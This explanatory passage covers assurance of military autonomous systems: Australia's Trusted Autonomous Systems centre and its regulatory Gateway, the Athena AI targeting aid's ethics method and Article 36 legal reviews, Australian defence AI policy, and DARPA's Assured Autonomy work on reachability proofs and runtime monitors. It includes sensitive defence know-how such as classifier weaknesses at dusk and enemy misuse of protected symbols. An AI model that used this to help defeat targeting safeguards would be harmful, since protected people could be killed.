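The centre also needed common-good activities because of its rules on intellectual property. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group, the company taking part in a project generally owned the resulting intellectual property, and Defence kept a free licence to use it for research. Thales therefore had a good reason to improve its mine-hunting vehicles, but no reason to write a guide that would help a competitor through the approvals process. The University of York's *Global collaboration to share expertise* names the two common-good activities as Ethics and Law of Autonomous Systems and Assurance of Autonomy. Rachel Horne, who led the assurance activity, described her job as working out why autonomous technology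 was hard to use in each domain and then removing some of the hurdles.

Defence's A$50 million went mostly to other work, paying for six of the 23 projects and one of the two activities. Queensland, which wanted to attract drone companies, funded the main products of Assurance of Autonomy, and so paid for much of the work on how those companies could get their machines approved. The activity that Defence funded was therefore presumably the one on ethics and law.

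### Townsville, 2021

More than 200 people from the armed forces, industry and universities attended the centre's symposium in Townsville in the week before Anzac Day, Australian Defence Magazine reported. Speakers from each service described their plans for robots, and Major General Mick Ryan and the analyst Marcus Hellyer argued for more spending. Almost 20 small Queensland companies also attended.

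Delegates also visited ReefWorks, a test range that the Australian Institute of Marine Science was preparing on the coast south of the city, and watched an autonomous boat there. They heard about a second Queensland range, for uncrewed aircraft, at Cloncurry. Ranges let a company run trials where there is little other traffic, and so collect evidence before it has permission to operate more widely. That evidence is limited to the conditions at the range, so a year of trials in warm water behind the Great Barrier Reef would not show how a boat performs in a winter storm off Tasmania.

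The symposium's sessions on law and assurance included a "pathfinder" for a national accreditation support facility. In slides from the following month, Scholz (2021), then the centre's chief executive, described the support as finding gaps in the approvals process, recording good practice and developing new standards. He also listed trials of detect-and-avoid equipment for uncrewed aircraft, with the Australian and American civil aviation regulators. The centre was also launching a course for marine surveyors, who inspect vessels before a regulator lets them operate. A surveyor who has seen only crewed boats may not know what to ask about an uncrewed one.

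The same concerns run through *Trust & Safety* (Devitt, Horne and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of an Australian robotics roadmap with contributors from the centre and elsewhere. It treats the assurance of algorithms, software, hardware and the complete robot as separate problems, and covers regulation in the air, at sea and on land.

### What the Gateway lets a developer do

The centre's main assurance product is the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Gateway, a free website for companies that need a regulator's permission. Advance Queensland, the state's innovation programme, lists three tools on it. A small company with a seven-metre uncrewed survey boat, for example, would start with the Maritime Regulatory Pathway Finder, which identifies the requirements and processes that apply to a particular vessel. Without it, the company would have to work these out from the legislation or pay an expert.

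The second tool deals with the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, which assume people are on board. For example, they require every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". The company needs to know what cameras, microphones or radar would meet that rule, and what trial would convince a regulator that they do. The tool sets out the capabilities a vessel needs to comply and how an operator can demonstrate compliance. In September 2022 operators tried out this guidance with real autonomous vessels at ReefWorks. Horne said the demonstration gave invaluable feedback for fine-tuning it (Australian Institute of Marine Science, 2022).

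For aircraft, the Specific Operations Exploration Tool helps an operator assess the risk to people on the ground and in the air. A company planning to fly over a suburb might find, before spending anything on tests, that a route over farmland would require far less evidence.

The Gateway also has information about the two test ranges and a voluntary code of practice for autonomous vessels, which applicants can use to show the Australian Maritime Safety Authority that they comply.

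These tools prepare a company to meet a regulator, who still makes the decision. They do not test anything or make a boat safer, but they may save a good deal of time. They may also reveal a missing capability early, when it is still cheap to add, whereas Euro Hawk's managers made such a discovery late, when it was expensive.

The maritime authority is also a civil regulator. Its permission would let the survey boat operate, but the navy would have to decide separately whether the boat was good enough at hunting mines and whether crews could rely on it when someone was jamming its navigation.

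### After the grant

The centre held its 2024 symposium, themed "Disruptive and Transformative Innovation", in Brisbane on 27 March, three months before the grant expired. The invitation, published by Defence Connect (2024), included the centre's uncertain "future in Defence innovation" as one reason to attend. It described the centre's record as three technologies on their way into military products and did not mention the Gateway.

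By then Schafer was calling the Gateway and the other assurance products part of the centre's "legacy". He said the lack of established, fit-for-purpose assurance and accreditation requirements had been a challenge for the centre. Defence could extend a centre of this kind once, by up to three years, but the grant record shows no extension.

The company continued operating after the grant ended. The Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)* records that it dropped "Defence CRC" from its name. AIDN's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, an industry directory entry that was online in June 2026, says the company offers military and civilian customers technology that lets one person command many robots. The entry mentions the company's history of joint projects for Defence, but it no longer describes a research centre and does not mention the Gateway.

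It is not publicly clear who maintains the Gateway now. If the maritime authority changes an exemption and nobody updates the Pathway Finder, the survey company may prepare the wrong application and be worse off than if it had telephoned the authority. Queensland paid to create the tools, but neither the state, the company nor a regulator appears to have published a commitment to keep them current.

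### Flight testers, academics and Parliament

The Royal Australian Air Force's test and evaluation directorate continues to run an annual flight test symposium for professional aircraft testers. The Department of Defence's *Australian Flight Test Symposium 2024* describes the event's purpose as sharing lessons and promoting safe and efficient testing.

The November 2024 programme in the Department of Defence's *Australian Flight Test Symposium* (2024) covered rockets and the F-35, but also included a fair amount on drones. One talk reviewed lessons from 20 years of drone testing, and officials from the civil regulator explained how to get permission for test flights. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, the air force's lead on responsible AI, spoke about developing, testing and using an AI-enabled fleet.

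Tim Grabert of the engineering company Nova Systems had perhaps the most relevant subject, the use of flight tests to validate a simulation of a small AI-enabled reconnaissance drone. If the simulator accurately predicts the results of a few dozen test flights, engineers have some reason to trust its predictions for thousands of cases they have not flown. They have less reason to trust it for cases that differ more from those they flew, especially when the system has a learned component.

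The 2025 meeting took place in Newcastle, New South Wales. In *Events*, the Flight Test Society of Australia told members to expect up to 200 registered attendees. The Department of Defence scheduled the next meeting for 25 and 26 November 2026 in Adelaide. The department also ran a webinar on its test and evaluation strategy in May 2025. The panel received more questions than it could answer, and the department published further responses afterwards, according to its *Test and Evaluation Industry session* (2025).

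In June 2024, the Australian National University organised a smaller workshop on the term "trust" with the Defence Science and Technology Group. People from the armed forces, industry and universities took part. *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* (Assaad, 2024) summarises their views. They thought arguments over what trust means were holding up practical work. They recommended agreeing a vocabulary for each context, classifying systems by what they can and cannot do, educating people about those limits, and designing future measures with the people they affect.

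The brief defines trust as "confidence in the reliability of a system" when people use it as intended. This is narrower than Lee and See's definition, which includes the person's uncertainty and vulnerability. It also leaves out the situations that gave the 2016 symposium its title. A commander may be confident that a drone works in the conditions its makers intended, but still have to decide what to do when it is jammed. Although the brief calls for a clear vocabulary, Assaad uses "trust" in it for both a human concept that machines cannot hold and a system's "standard of operation", which is closer to trustworthiness.

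Assaad's most practical suggestion is to encourage trustworthiness through non-legal incentives like car safety ratings, because regulation lags behind technology and no law yet requires anyone to assure trustworthiness. No law obliges car manufacturers to obtain the ratings that the independent body ANCAP publishes in Australia and New Zealand, but buyers look at them, so manufacturers compete to do well. Drones would be harder to rate. A crash test is repeatable and its result stays valid for that car, whereas a drone's score would depend heavily on which conditions the testers chose and might no longer hold after a software update.

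Parliament had different priorities, and most of the evidence its committee heard in November 2025 concerned what to buy and how fast Australian factories could make it. The committee's findings appear in *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. At the time of the hearing, the government had committed more than A$10 billion to such systems. Ryan, by then retired, said that Australia would probably need the capacity to build hundreds of thousands of short-range drones in a war.

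The committee therefore recommended that planners consider small, cheap, expendable systems and that the next industry strategy explain how production would grow. It also recommended that the government ensure the rules governing autonomous systems in the armed forces suit their purpose and take proper account of international humanitarian law. None of the three recommendations addressed testing capacity, even though an army that replaces its drones every few months will need to assess new ones just as often.

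The committee acknowledged that it had received limited evidence of how Defence ensures that it follows international policy, yet it was satisfied that the armed forces were complying. It may be right, but on that evidence its conclusion rests mostly on confidence in the institution. Ryan offered a better reason for optimism, arguing that armies have thousands of years of practice in overseeing subordinates and holding them accountable, and need only adapt that practice to machines. Adapting it is difficult, however. An officer can judge a new lieutenant partly because lieutenants resemble one another and can explain themselves, while a neural network may fail in ways that no lieutenant would.

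### Looking for an approval

The meetings helped people keep working together. Jason Scholz introduced the resilience theme in 2016 and was running the research centre by 2021. Horne, Assaad and the roboticist Hanna Kurniawati contributed to the 2021 chapter on trust and safety and took part in the 2024 workshop. The research agenda also lasted. In his slides, Zelinsky asked for machines that could operate alone for long periods and repair their own teams, and the centre's stated aims included self-sufficient, survivable systems.

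The shared vocabulary spread less widely. Parliament's committee noted that witnesses often used "uncrewed" and "autonomous" interchangeably, nearly ten years after Zelinsky based his argument on the difference between automation and autonomy. In November 2026, Ferguson was still asking in *Embracing autonomy in the land domain* (2026) how anyone could validate the many autonomous systems on the market and make them work together.

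No published approval of a system cites the symposia or the centre's tools as a reason for the decision. Stotz, Catton and Cameron's *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS) Australian Code of Practice* shows that naval architects have applied the centre's code to the design of new vessels. The purchase orders for Athena AI and the adoption of Consunet's software show that Defence wanted the products, but not that the centre's assurance work made them easier to approve.

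In an undated survey, Trusted Autonomous Systems asked companies whether they had used the Gateway or the code to help them get a certificate or other approval, and whether they had found them useful. The answers do not seem to be public.

The lack of a documented case is fairly weak evidence that the tools failed. Regulators rarely publish which guidance an applicant read, and a company that learned from the Pathway Finder that it needed an exemption would leave no record of using it. The maritime authority could learn more from its own files by comparing how long applications took, and how often it had to ask for missing information, with and without the code. Companies that follow a voluntary code may be better organised than others, so the fairest comparison would be between the same companies' applications before and after the code appeared.

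## Athena AI: legal and ethical assurance of an Australian targeting aid

Athena AI is software that examines camera images and warns its operator about people and objects that the law protects from attack. It came out of Australia's research centre for trusted autonomous systems, and a small Brisbane company of the same name makes it. The software does not decide whether to attack, but its mistakes could still contribute to an unlawful death.

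### What the software looks for

The main component is a classifier, a neural network that sorts its inputs into categories. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a case study of the project, lists as categories signs of surrender or injury, non-combatants, and protected symbols such as the red cross. When the network recognises one of these, it alerts the operator that the person or object cannot be targeted.

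The software also helps operators assess the risk to bystanders. A vehicle driving through a town may be a lawful target on an empty road, but a few seconds later it may be next to a crowded bus. The operator has to consider where the weapon will land, what it will do to the vehicle, and what else it will damage, and the answers change as the vehicle moves. Athena AI shows the probability of blast damage and confidence levels for its classifications.

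The project drew on the idea of "minimally just" AI, which recognises what is forbidden and leaves all other moral judgements to people. This is a narrower task than choosing targets, but recognising surrender is still hard. It varies more than a red cross on a white background, which looks much the same everywhere, because a surrendering soldier may wave a shirt, drop a rifle or, if wounded, raise only one arm.

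An operator also must not treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack. It may mean that the network found nothing protected, or that smoke hid the person's hands.

A warning is not conclusive either. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the report that gave the case study its title, cites the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and later attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The attackers mistook the hospitals for military targets even though the hospitals had reported their locations. A classifier might have recognised the markings, but it could not have corrected the separate failure to check the no-strike list. Fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan have also used ambulances as bombs, and an enemy who knows about the software could paint a red crescent on an ammunition truck. The network can detect the symbol,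 but a person has to judge whether the vehicle is really an ambulance.

### Five facets and three tools

The method that Devitt and colleagues describe came from a 2019 workshop in Canberra, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Only 56 of them used the online platform, where participants proposed 84 statements about ethical AI, added evidence for or against them, and voted. The organisers kept the statements with enough evidence, enough contributors and more than 80% agreement. They also consulted defence officials, and arrived at 20 topics grouped under five headings called facets. The report is not official defence policy.

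Each facet asks a question about a project. Roberson and colleagues describe how the Athena AI team answered them:

| Facet | Question | The team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the AI? | People make the decisions, and need training in when to cross-check the software |
| Governance | How do people control it? | A legal and ethical framework guides development |
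| Trust | How can people trust it? | Engineers keep separate data for training, verification and validation |
| Law | How can people use it lawfully? | The team worked with specialists in the legal review of weapons |
| Traceability | How do people record its actions? | Engineers can trace each network to its training data and test results |

The method also has three tools. The first is a six-step checklist in which a team describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how the AI will work with its operators and resist misuse, and which ethical frameworks apply. The team also brings in experts and chooses methods of verification and validation.

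The second tool, the risk matrix, is a table in which the team records each ethical issue, the action it will take, who is responsible and the deadline. For larger projects whose ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", which the report does not specify, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. This plan sets out when and how the contractor will test the legal and ethical aspects of the software, and how it will supervise subcontractors. The report includes only a draft template, which Defence had not approved.

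### From legal scenarios to a 70-page framework

The Athena AI project began in 2018, before the method existed. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which someone had to make a difficult targeting decision with limited intelligence. Academics, defence scientists and companies reviewed the scenarios, and the team used them to design the operator's display and decide which legal rules the software should apply.

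In 2019, philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists joined the team for workshops on how software might support the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may fire). They had to consider how to express each rule in code. "Do not attack someone who has surrendered" is clear enough to a soldier, but a programmer also needs to know which movements count as surrender and what the software should do if the person picks up a rifle again.

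The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews it every six months, taking into account the network's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts. But if engineers retrained the network every month, they would produce six versions between reviews, and each would need its own tests.

The team used a questionnaire called the Data Ethics Canvas to examine where its data came from, whether the data were biased, and what would happen if the system mislabelled something. The team added the risks it found to the risk matrix, which it reviews at each project milestone and at intervals in between.

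The traceability records are probably the most useful product of this work. For each network, the team can look up the training data, the settings, the results on unseen footage, and the standard it had to meet. If a network missed people surrendering in snow during a trial, engineers could check whether its training data included any snow and which other networks were trained on the same images.

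### A risk-matrix entry for a missed surrender

The entry below is hypothetical because the project's own matrix is not public. The first eight rows follow Devitt and colleagues' template. The last two are additions, because the template has no separate place for a test or the risk that remains after it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Train the network to recognise surrender |
| Ethical issue | Law: protected symbols and surrender |
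| Risk | High. The network misses the signal, the operator takes silence as clearance, and an attack kills someone who has surrendered |
| Actions | Add footage of partly hidden signals; mark people the network cannot assess; train operators to look for themselves |
| Timeline | Before the first field trial, then after every retraining |
| Outcome | Fewer missed signals, and fewer operators who rely on silence |
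| Owner | A named engineer for the network and a named Army officer for the training |
| Status | Daylight: ready for a decision. Dusk: open |
| Test | 600 staged surrenders that the network has never seen, 60 of them at dusk |
| Residual risk | Daylight: 3 of 540 missed. Dusk: 9 of 60 missed |

The network misses 12 of the 600 surrenders (2%) overall, but the rate is about 0.6% in daylight and 15% at dusk. Allowing for chance, the daylight result supports a claim of a miss rate below about 1.4% (the 95% upper bound). An officer might accept that risk and restrict the surrender function to daylight until engineers have improved it.

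Marking people the network cannot assess is hard because a classifier can assign high confidence to a picture unlike anything in its training data. Devitt and colleagues therefore want two kinds of confidence, one that the label is right and another that the network has been trained on that sort of object.

The risk to the surrendering person also depends on the operator. Suppose operators without the software miss 10% of surrenders. If they always heeded its warnings, they could miss only the 2% for which it gave none. If their mistakes were unrelated to the network's, both would miss 10% of that 2%, or one surrender in 500. But dusk and smoke make surrenders harder for both to recognise, and if operators miss half of the signals that the network misses, the figure is one in 100. If operators ignore the warnings, they still miss one in ten, however good the network is.

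Another weakness of the template is that it asks teams to estimate the risk to "the project objectives". In its completed example, about removing bias, the suggested benefit is more support from stakeholders. But an undetected attack on a surrendering soldier might do the project no harm. A team should rate the harm to that soldier first and record the risk to the project separately.

### Is there independent evidence?

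Six people wrote the case study: Stephen Bornstein, the company's chief executive; four people from the research centre that supported the project; and the lawyer Rain Liivoja, who helped to lead the centre's work on ethics and law. Because of these ties, the study is weak evidence of whether the project succeeded, though it is a good source on what the team did. Some of the ideas for the method's tools also came from the project, so the project is not an independent test of those tools.

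Roberson and colleagues give no error rates. Their description of the traceability records implies that the company has such figures, so it should be able to publish at least a summary, although a detailed list of failures would help an enemy. They mention plans for an independent human factors evaluation by Australia's defence science agency. In a sales sheet, Athena AI (2023) lists independent reviews by the agency's human factors group and by Deakin University. Neither review appears to be public.

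Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra have since tested whether labels like Athena AI's change what people do. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a phone or camera. The cadets were allowed to shoot, by clicking a mouse, only if they had positively identified hostile intent. The on-screen labels were correct in some clips, wrong in others and absent in the rest.

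The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Wrong labels did not noticeably mislead them, which is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but correct labels did not noticeably prevent mistakes either.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. The cadets made 972 decisions, or about 324 for each kind of label if the clips were evenly divided. If they were right 85% of the time (a made-up figure for illustration) and each decision was independent, the difference between correct labels and no labels would be uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way. An aid that prevented one wrongful shooting in every 50 decisions would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably not have detected that benefit.

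The scenes were also fairly easy to judge. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same research and limits the finding to straightforward situations in which people trust their own eyes. The cadets could see the stranger, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 had little more than a symbol on a screen. Labels may affect decisions much more, for better or worse, when the picture is poor or an operator has six video feeds to watch.

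Dobos and colleagues describe the labels as imitations of what Athena AI might produce, while Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say they used Athena AI itself. Either way, the experiment tested the cadets' decisions, not the classifier's accuracy. It also concerned armed and unarmed strangers, so it gives no direct evidence about surrender or red crosses.

### A second trial, on an imagined command system

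The method's other published trial examined hypothetical software that would let one person command many uncrewed vehicles. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, call the trial the method's first formal application. They based the software on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used the prototype to manage 17 vehicles, which would normally take about 68 people.

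The trial was small, with one person working full-time for three months. It used parts of the checklist but neither of the other tools. Gaetjens and colleagues read documents, watched a demonstration, interviewed six experts (two of whom had also co-written the report) and checked all 20 topics for risks. They then wrote seven scenarios of how things might go wrong.

In one scenario, a ground robot enters a building and finds toys and children's books. The system classifies the people inside as probably children but gives no confidence rating. Soldiers nearby think they are enemy fighters. The commander believes the system and orders tear gas instead of an assault, and the fighters come out shooting. Soldiers die because the system mistook fighters for children, and a similar mistake by Athena AI could also lead to soldiers' deaths. If the commander had known that the system had seen only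 toys and books, she could have weighed that evidence against the soldiers' report.

In another scenario, a cyberattack disables the software while one operator is managing 30 vehicles. The operator must then do the work of about 120 people by hand, after months without practice.

The Athena AI case study mostly describes problems that the team addressed. Gaetjens and colleagues, who had no product to defend, found more gaps. They recommended that Defence write policies on accountability for decisions made with AI, on training, and on data, although they had not had time to check fully which policies already existed. They also said the method itself needed a glossary, a guidebook for the tools and clearer links between the tools and the facets. They suggested rating each topic from one to three for a given system, so that a small team could start with the serious risks.

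These are useful results for three months' work, but they came from people thinking carefully about a system that did not exist. Kate Devitt is also an author of both the method and the two trials. A stronger test would give two teams the same project, have only one use the method, and count the serious problems each team found before field trials exposed them.

### When a new version needs a new legal review

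Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that its users cannot aim at a military target would fail this review. A weapon might be lawful at sea but unlawful in a town, and the state should record that difference in its review.

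The duty to review belongs to the state. A company can supply evidence and hire advisers, as Athena AI did, but the advisers' approval does not replace the government's own review.

There is a good argument for reviewing camera software as part of a weapon system once soldiers use it to choose or reject targets, even if it only issues warnings, because it is then part of how they fight. Athena AI's makers planned for such a review from early on. Roberson and colleagues note that reviews usually come late in a purchase, and they want lawyers involved from the design stage. If a lawyer says at that stage that operators need to see the network's confidence, the display is easy to change. Lawyers who have helped to design a system may find it harder to reject, so someone else should carry out the final review. No outcome of an Article 36 review of Athena AI appears to be public.

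The article does not define "new", so it is unclear whether a retrained network needs another review. A workable test is whether the change affects any fact the earlier legal conclusion relied on. Changing the colour of the warning box normally wouldn't affect any, but retraining the network to recognise fishing boats might, because retraining can alter its behaviour on other pictures. Engineers should repeat the surrender tests after retraining. If the daylight miss rate is still below the limit the lawyers accepted, a note in the file may be enough. If it has risen from 0.6% to 5%, the lawyers need to review the network again.

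A new use can require another review even if the software has not changed. In 2023 the company made its first export sale, for use by the US Department of Defense. *DoD will buy AI UAS technology from Athena AI and Tomahawk Robotics* (Taylor, 2023) reports the company's description of a product that analyses video from uncrewed vehicles to detect "threats or objects of interest". Wrongly detecting a rifle may prompt an unlawful attack, whereas wrongly detecting a red cross may delay a lawful one. Evidence that the software is safe for issuing warnings therefore does not show that it is safe for finding threats.

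The company's 2023 sales sheet also mentions planning for Article 36 reviews of "sensor to shooter links", which pass information from a camera to the person or system that will fire. Such a link may leave the operator much less time to notice a mistake, which is a good reason for a new review.

### Australia's policy settings of March 2026

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, sets general rules for military AI. The rules cover the armed forces, the department and the submarine agency, and apply from research to disposal. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, follows its own framework.

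The settings partly provide the accountability policy that Gaetjens and colleagues wanted. Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it at its current stage. This officer may delegate work but remains accountable. When the capability passes to another officer, for example on entering service, the outgoing officer must document the handover and explain the risks, limitations and controls.

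In the surrender example, the officer in charge of development would have to tell the officer receiving the software that it missed 15% of surrenders at dusk. The receiving officer could then restrict its use to daylight, but could not later claim not to have known about the problem. Patriot's operators never received such a warning about its known classification fault.

The use of AI must be lawful, and must also follow five principles:

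- An identifiable official must be accountable for every outcome.
- Designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm that they can reasonably anticipate.
- People must be able to trace how the system's inputs relate to its outputs.
- Officials must consider how the system could affect people.
- The system must work reliably and securely in well-defined uses, with provision for failure.

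Controls must be proportionate to the possible consequences, so software that orders spare parts needs less scrutiny than software that identifies targets. The officer must also choose a control model, which describes how people will direct the system and how it will interact with other machines. Examples range from direct human supervision to machines working together as a team. For AI in a weapon system, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether, and at what stages, an Article 36 review is necessary. This requirement allows for repeated reviews but does not specify what should trigger them.

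The settings contain very little about testing. They call for "robust Test and Evaluation" but do not specify how many trials are needed, who should run them, or which to repeat after retraining. Two conscientious officers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same Athena AI test results, and both could claim to have followed the policy.

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) made a wider complaint three months after the release, without naming the settings. It called for points at which a system must wait for human review, a way to audit important decisions made with AI, and a clear statement of what Australia will not delegate to machines. The settings partly meet the demand for audits, through traceability and reviews after incidents, but they do not list any decisions that machines may never make. The piece is less reliable on the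 law. It describes Article 36 as requiring informed human judgement in targeting, but Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons.

There is a good case for keeping the main policy general. It has to cover a chatbot that answers questions about leave and a classifier that detects surrendering soldiers, and no single number of trials would suit both. Detailed rules also go out of date. The Australian settings apply to every kind of AI, including kinds that the more specific US test manual leaves out for now, and are meant to be supplemented by more detailed policies and procedures.

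But some testing rules belong in the main document because they would apply to almost any learned component and would not depend on current technology. The document could require test results for each important condition as well as an average, a repeat of safety-critical tests after every retraining, and testers who do not work for the developer. Under these rules, someone other than the company selling Athena AI would count its missed surrenders again for every new version, both in daylight and at dusk.

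## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme: evidence for controllers that learn

If a team recounted Athena AI's missed surrenders after every retraining, it would learn a lot about the conditions it tested but little about any others. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted evidence that also covered untested conditions. In August 2017 it launched the Assured Autonomy programme, which DARPA (2017) presented as a way to make driverless vehicles and drones more predictable as they learn.

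The programme aimed for "continual assurance", which DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy* defines as assurance that engineers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate while the system operates. DARPA argued that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it enters service. It defined learned components broadly, including both classifiers trained on labelled examples and controllers trained by trial and reward.

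Three groups tested the methods on vehicles. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on aircraft taxiing. HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on an off-road vehicle, and Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle. Other participants included the research institute SRI and the software company Galois. SRI's project page, *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*, lists funding of about $2 million, and Galois' *Assured Learning* describes the company's part in the programme.

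DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports the results of the 18-month first phase. In a live test, software on a small Boeing aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and steered round it. When something obscured the camera, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. HRL's software sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and obstacles, and the Army vehicle used the result to navigate. DARPA does not give the number of attempts or failures for any of the vehicles. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The programme was still on a Pentagon test office's project list in May 2022, according to DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022).

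### An underwater vehicle that follows a pipe

Vanderbilt's published work uses a BlueROV2, a cheap six-thruster underwater vehicle that an operator normally controls through a cable. In simulation, engineers made it autonomously follow a pipeline across the seabed and avoid obstacles. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulties in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*: unpredictable currents, reliance on sonar instead of clear images, no satellite navigation, and poor communications.

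The vehicle uses two side-facing sonars to look for the pipe and a forward-facing one to look for obstacles. One neural network labels the images from the side-facing sonars, and another diagnoses thruster faults.

Design-time analysis starts with the hazards, such as a rock on the route, and how each could lead to an accident. Vanderbilt's engineers also built ALC, a set of software tools for modelling the vehicle's architecture, collecting data, and training and verifying its networks. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021), the programme combines proofs and simulations that explore how the vehicle could behave, monitors that keep it within or close to the behaviour engineers have analysed, and tools that assemble the evidence into an assurance case.

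In the test with Northrop Grumman, the vehicle had to inspect structures on the seabed without a map. DARPA reported that machine learning significantly reduced the time and energy needed and combined several missions into one, but gave no figures. These gains in efficiency do not necessarily make the inspection safer.

### Proving what a network can do

Reachability analysis works out every result a system could produce from a given range of starting points. A very small network, with one input *x* and one output *y*, is enough to show how:

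*y* = max(0, *x* − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

Each "max" is an artificial neuron that outputs zero unless its sum is positive. Suppose *x* is a sonar reading between 0 and 1, and *y* is a steering command that must never exceed 0.75. A tester could try a thousand values of *x* but would always leave values in between untested.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of reachability analysis, follows ranges instead of single values. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first neuron's output is between 0 and 0.5. The second neuron's output has the same range. Adding the two ranges puts *y* between 0 and 1.

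The true range is only 0 to 0.5. The first neuron reaches 0.5 when *x* is 1, and the second when *x* is 0, so they can never both reach it at once. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons receive the same *x*, so it allows for an impossible case in which both are at their maximum.

The bound of 1 is valid because the calculated range always contains the true one. The network obeys the 0.75 limit, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Failing to prove that a network is safe is therefore not evidence that it is dangerous.

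Splitting the input range gives a tighter bound. When *x* is between 0 and 0.5, the first neuron always outputs zero, so *y* cannot exceed 0.5. In the upper half, the second neuron always outputs zero and the same bound holds, so the two halves together prove the limit. Splitting the range at 0.4 instead gives a bound of 0.6, which is still good enough.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. The BlueROV2's fault-diagnosing network has 304 neurons in its hidden layers. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2^304 combinations, a number with 92 digits. Most of them can't occur, but the analysis still has to rule them out. Practical tools split a range only where the bound is too loose to settle the question.

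A moving vehicle adds another difficulty, because each command changes what its sensors detect next. Engineers have to calculate a range of possible commands, then the range of positions they could lead to, then the next range of commands, and so on. Overestimates compound, so if every step made the range 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times its true width after 50 steps. Farrell and colleagues report that the underwater project also used online reachability, in which the vehicle makes shorter calculations during the mission with up-to-date information about its surroundings.

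Engineers on the project verified the networks that label sonar images and some aspects of the vehicle's complete control loop. Such proofs cover only the properties that engineers specify. Suppose they proved that the vehicle always stays within ten metres of the pipe's *estimated* position. If the network mistook a trench for the pipe, the vehicle could follow the trench for kilometres without violating the specification.

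A proof about the whole vehicle also depends on a model of the sea. If the model assumes that currents never exceed half a metre per second, it allows for at most five metres of drift in ten seconds. A current of one metre per second would carry the vehicle ten metres, perhaps into a rock that the proof had shown it would miss, even though the mathematics was correct.

One response is to monitor the assumptions during the mission. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) discusses how to combine the confidence of several such monitors. It used an underwater simulator that Northrop Grumman helped to develop. A monitor for strong currents would help here, but only if someone had listed the current as an assumption.

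### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A neural network gives an answer even when its input is unlike anything in its training data. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on data from 349 simulated runs to diagnose faults in the BlueROV2's thrusters. The network identifies which thruster is faulty, and roughly how badly, from the commands sent to the six thrusters, their speeds and the requested change of heading. It was right about 93% of the time on readings from those runs that were held back from training, but only 84% of the time on new missions with sharper turns.

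The team added a monitor to estimate how far each diagnosis can be trusted. A second network, trained to place readings with the same diagnosis close together, converts each reading into a point. The monitor measures the distance from a new reading to the centre of its proposed group and divides it by the distance to the nearest other group. A high ratio means the reading fits its proposed group badly.

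The monitor then compares this ratio with the ratios for readings that engineers set aside for calibration. If only 6 of 200 calibration readings fitted as badly, the new diagnosis would have a "credibility" of 3%. The monitor also calculates "confidence", which is high when no other diagnosis fits well.

An evaluator combines the two scores to accept or reject the diagnosis. The best weights were 0.9 for credibility and −0.3 for confidence. The negative weight makes the evaluator most likely to reject unfamiliar readings, which fit no diagnosis.

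Stojcsics and colleagues report that recall rose from 84.05% to 98.37% with the monitor and evaluator, which rejected 12.54% of the diagnoses. The published figures fit together only if 98.37% is the share of correct diagnoses that the evaluator kept, not the share of faults that the vehicle recognised. On that reading, about 840 of every 1,000 diagnoses were correct, and the evaluator kept about 827 of these along with 48 wrong ones. Errors therefore fell from 16% of all diagnoses to about 5.5% of the accepted ones.

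The vehicle responds to an accepted fault diagnosis by adjusting its other thrusters. It failed to finish 27 of 60 simulated missions without this response and six with it. All six involved a rear thruster working at 41% efficiency. The team did not run the missions with the diagnosis but without the monitor, so the results do not show how much the monitor contributed.

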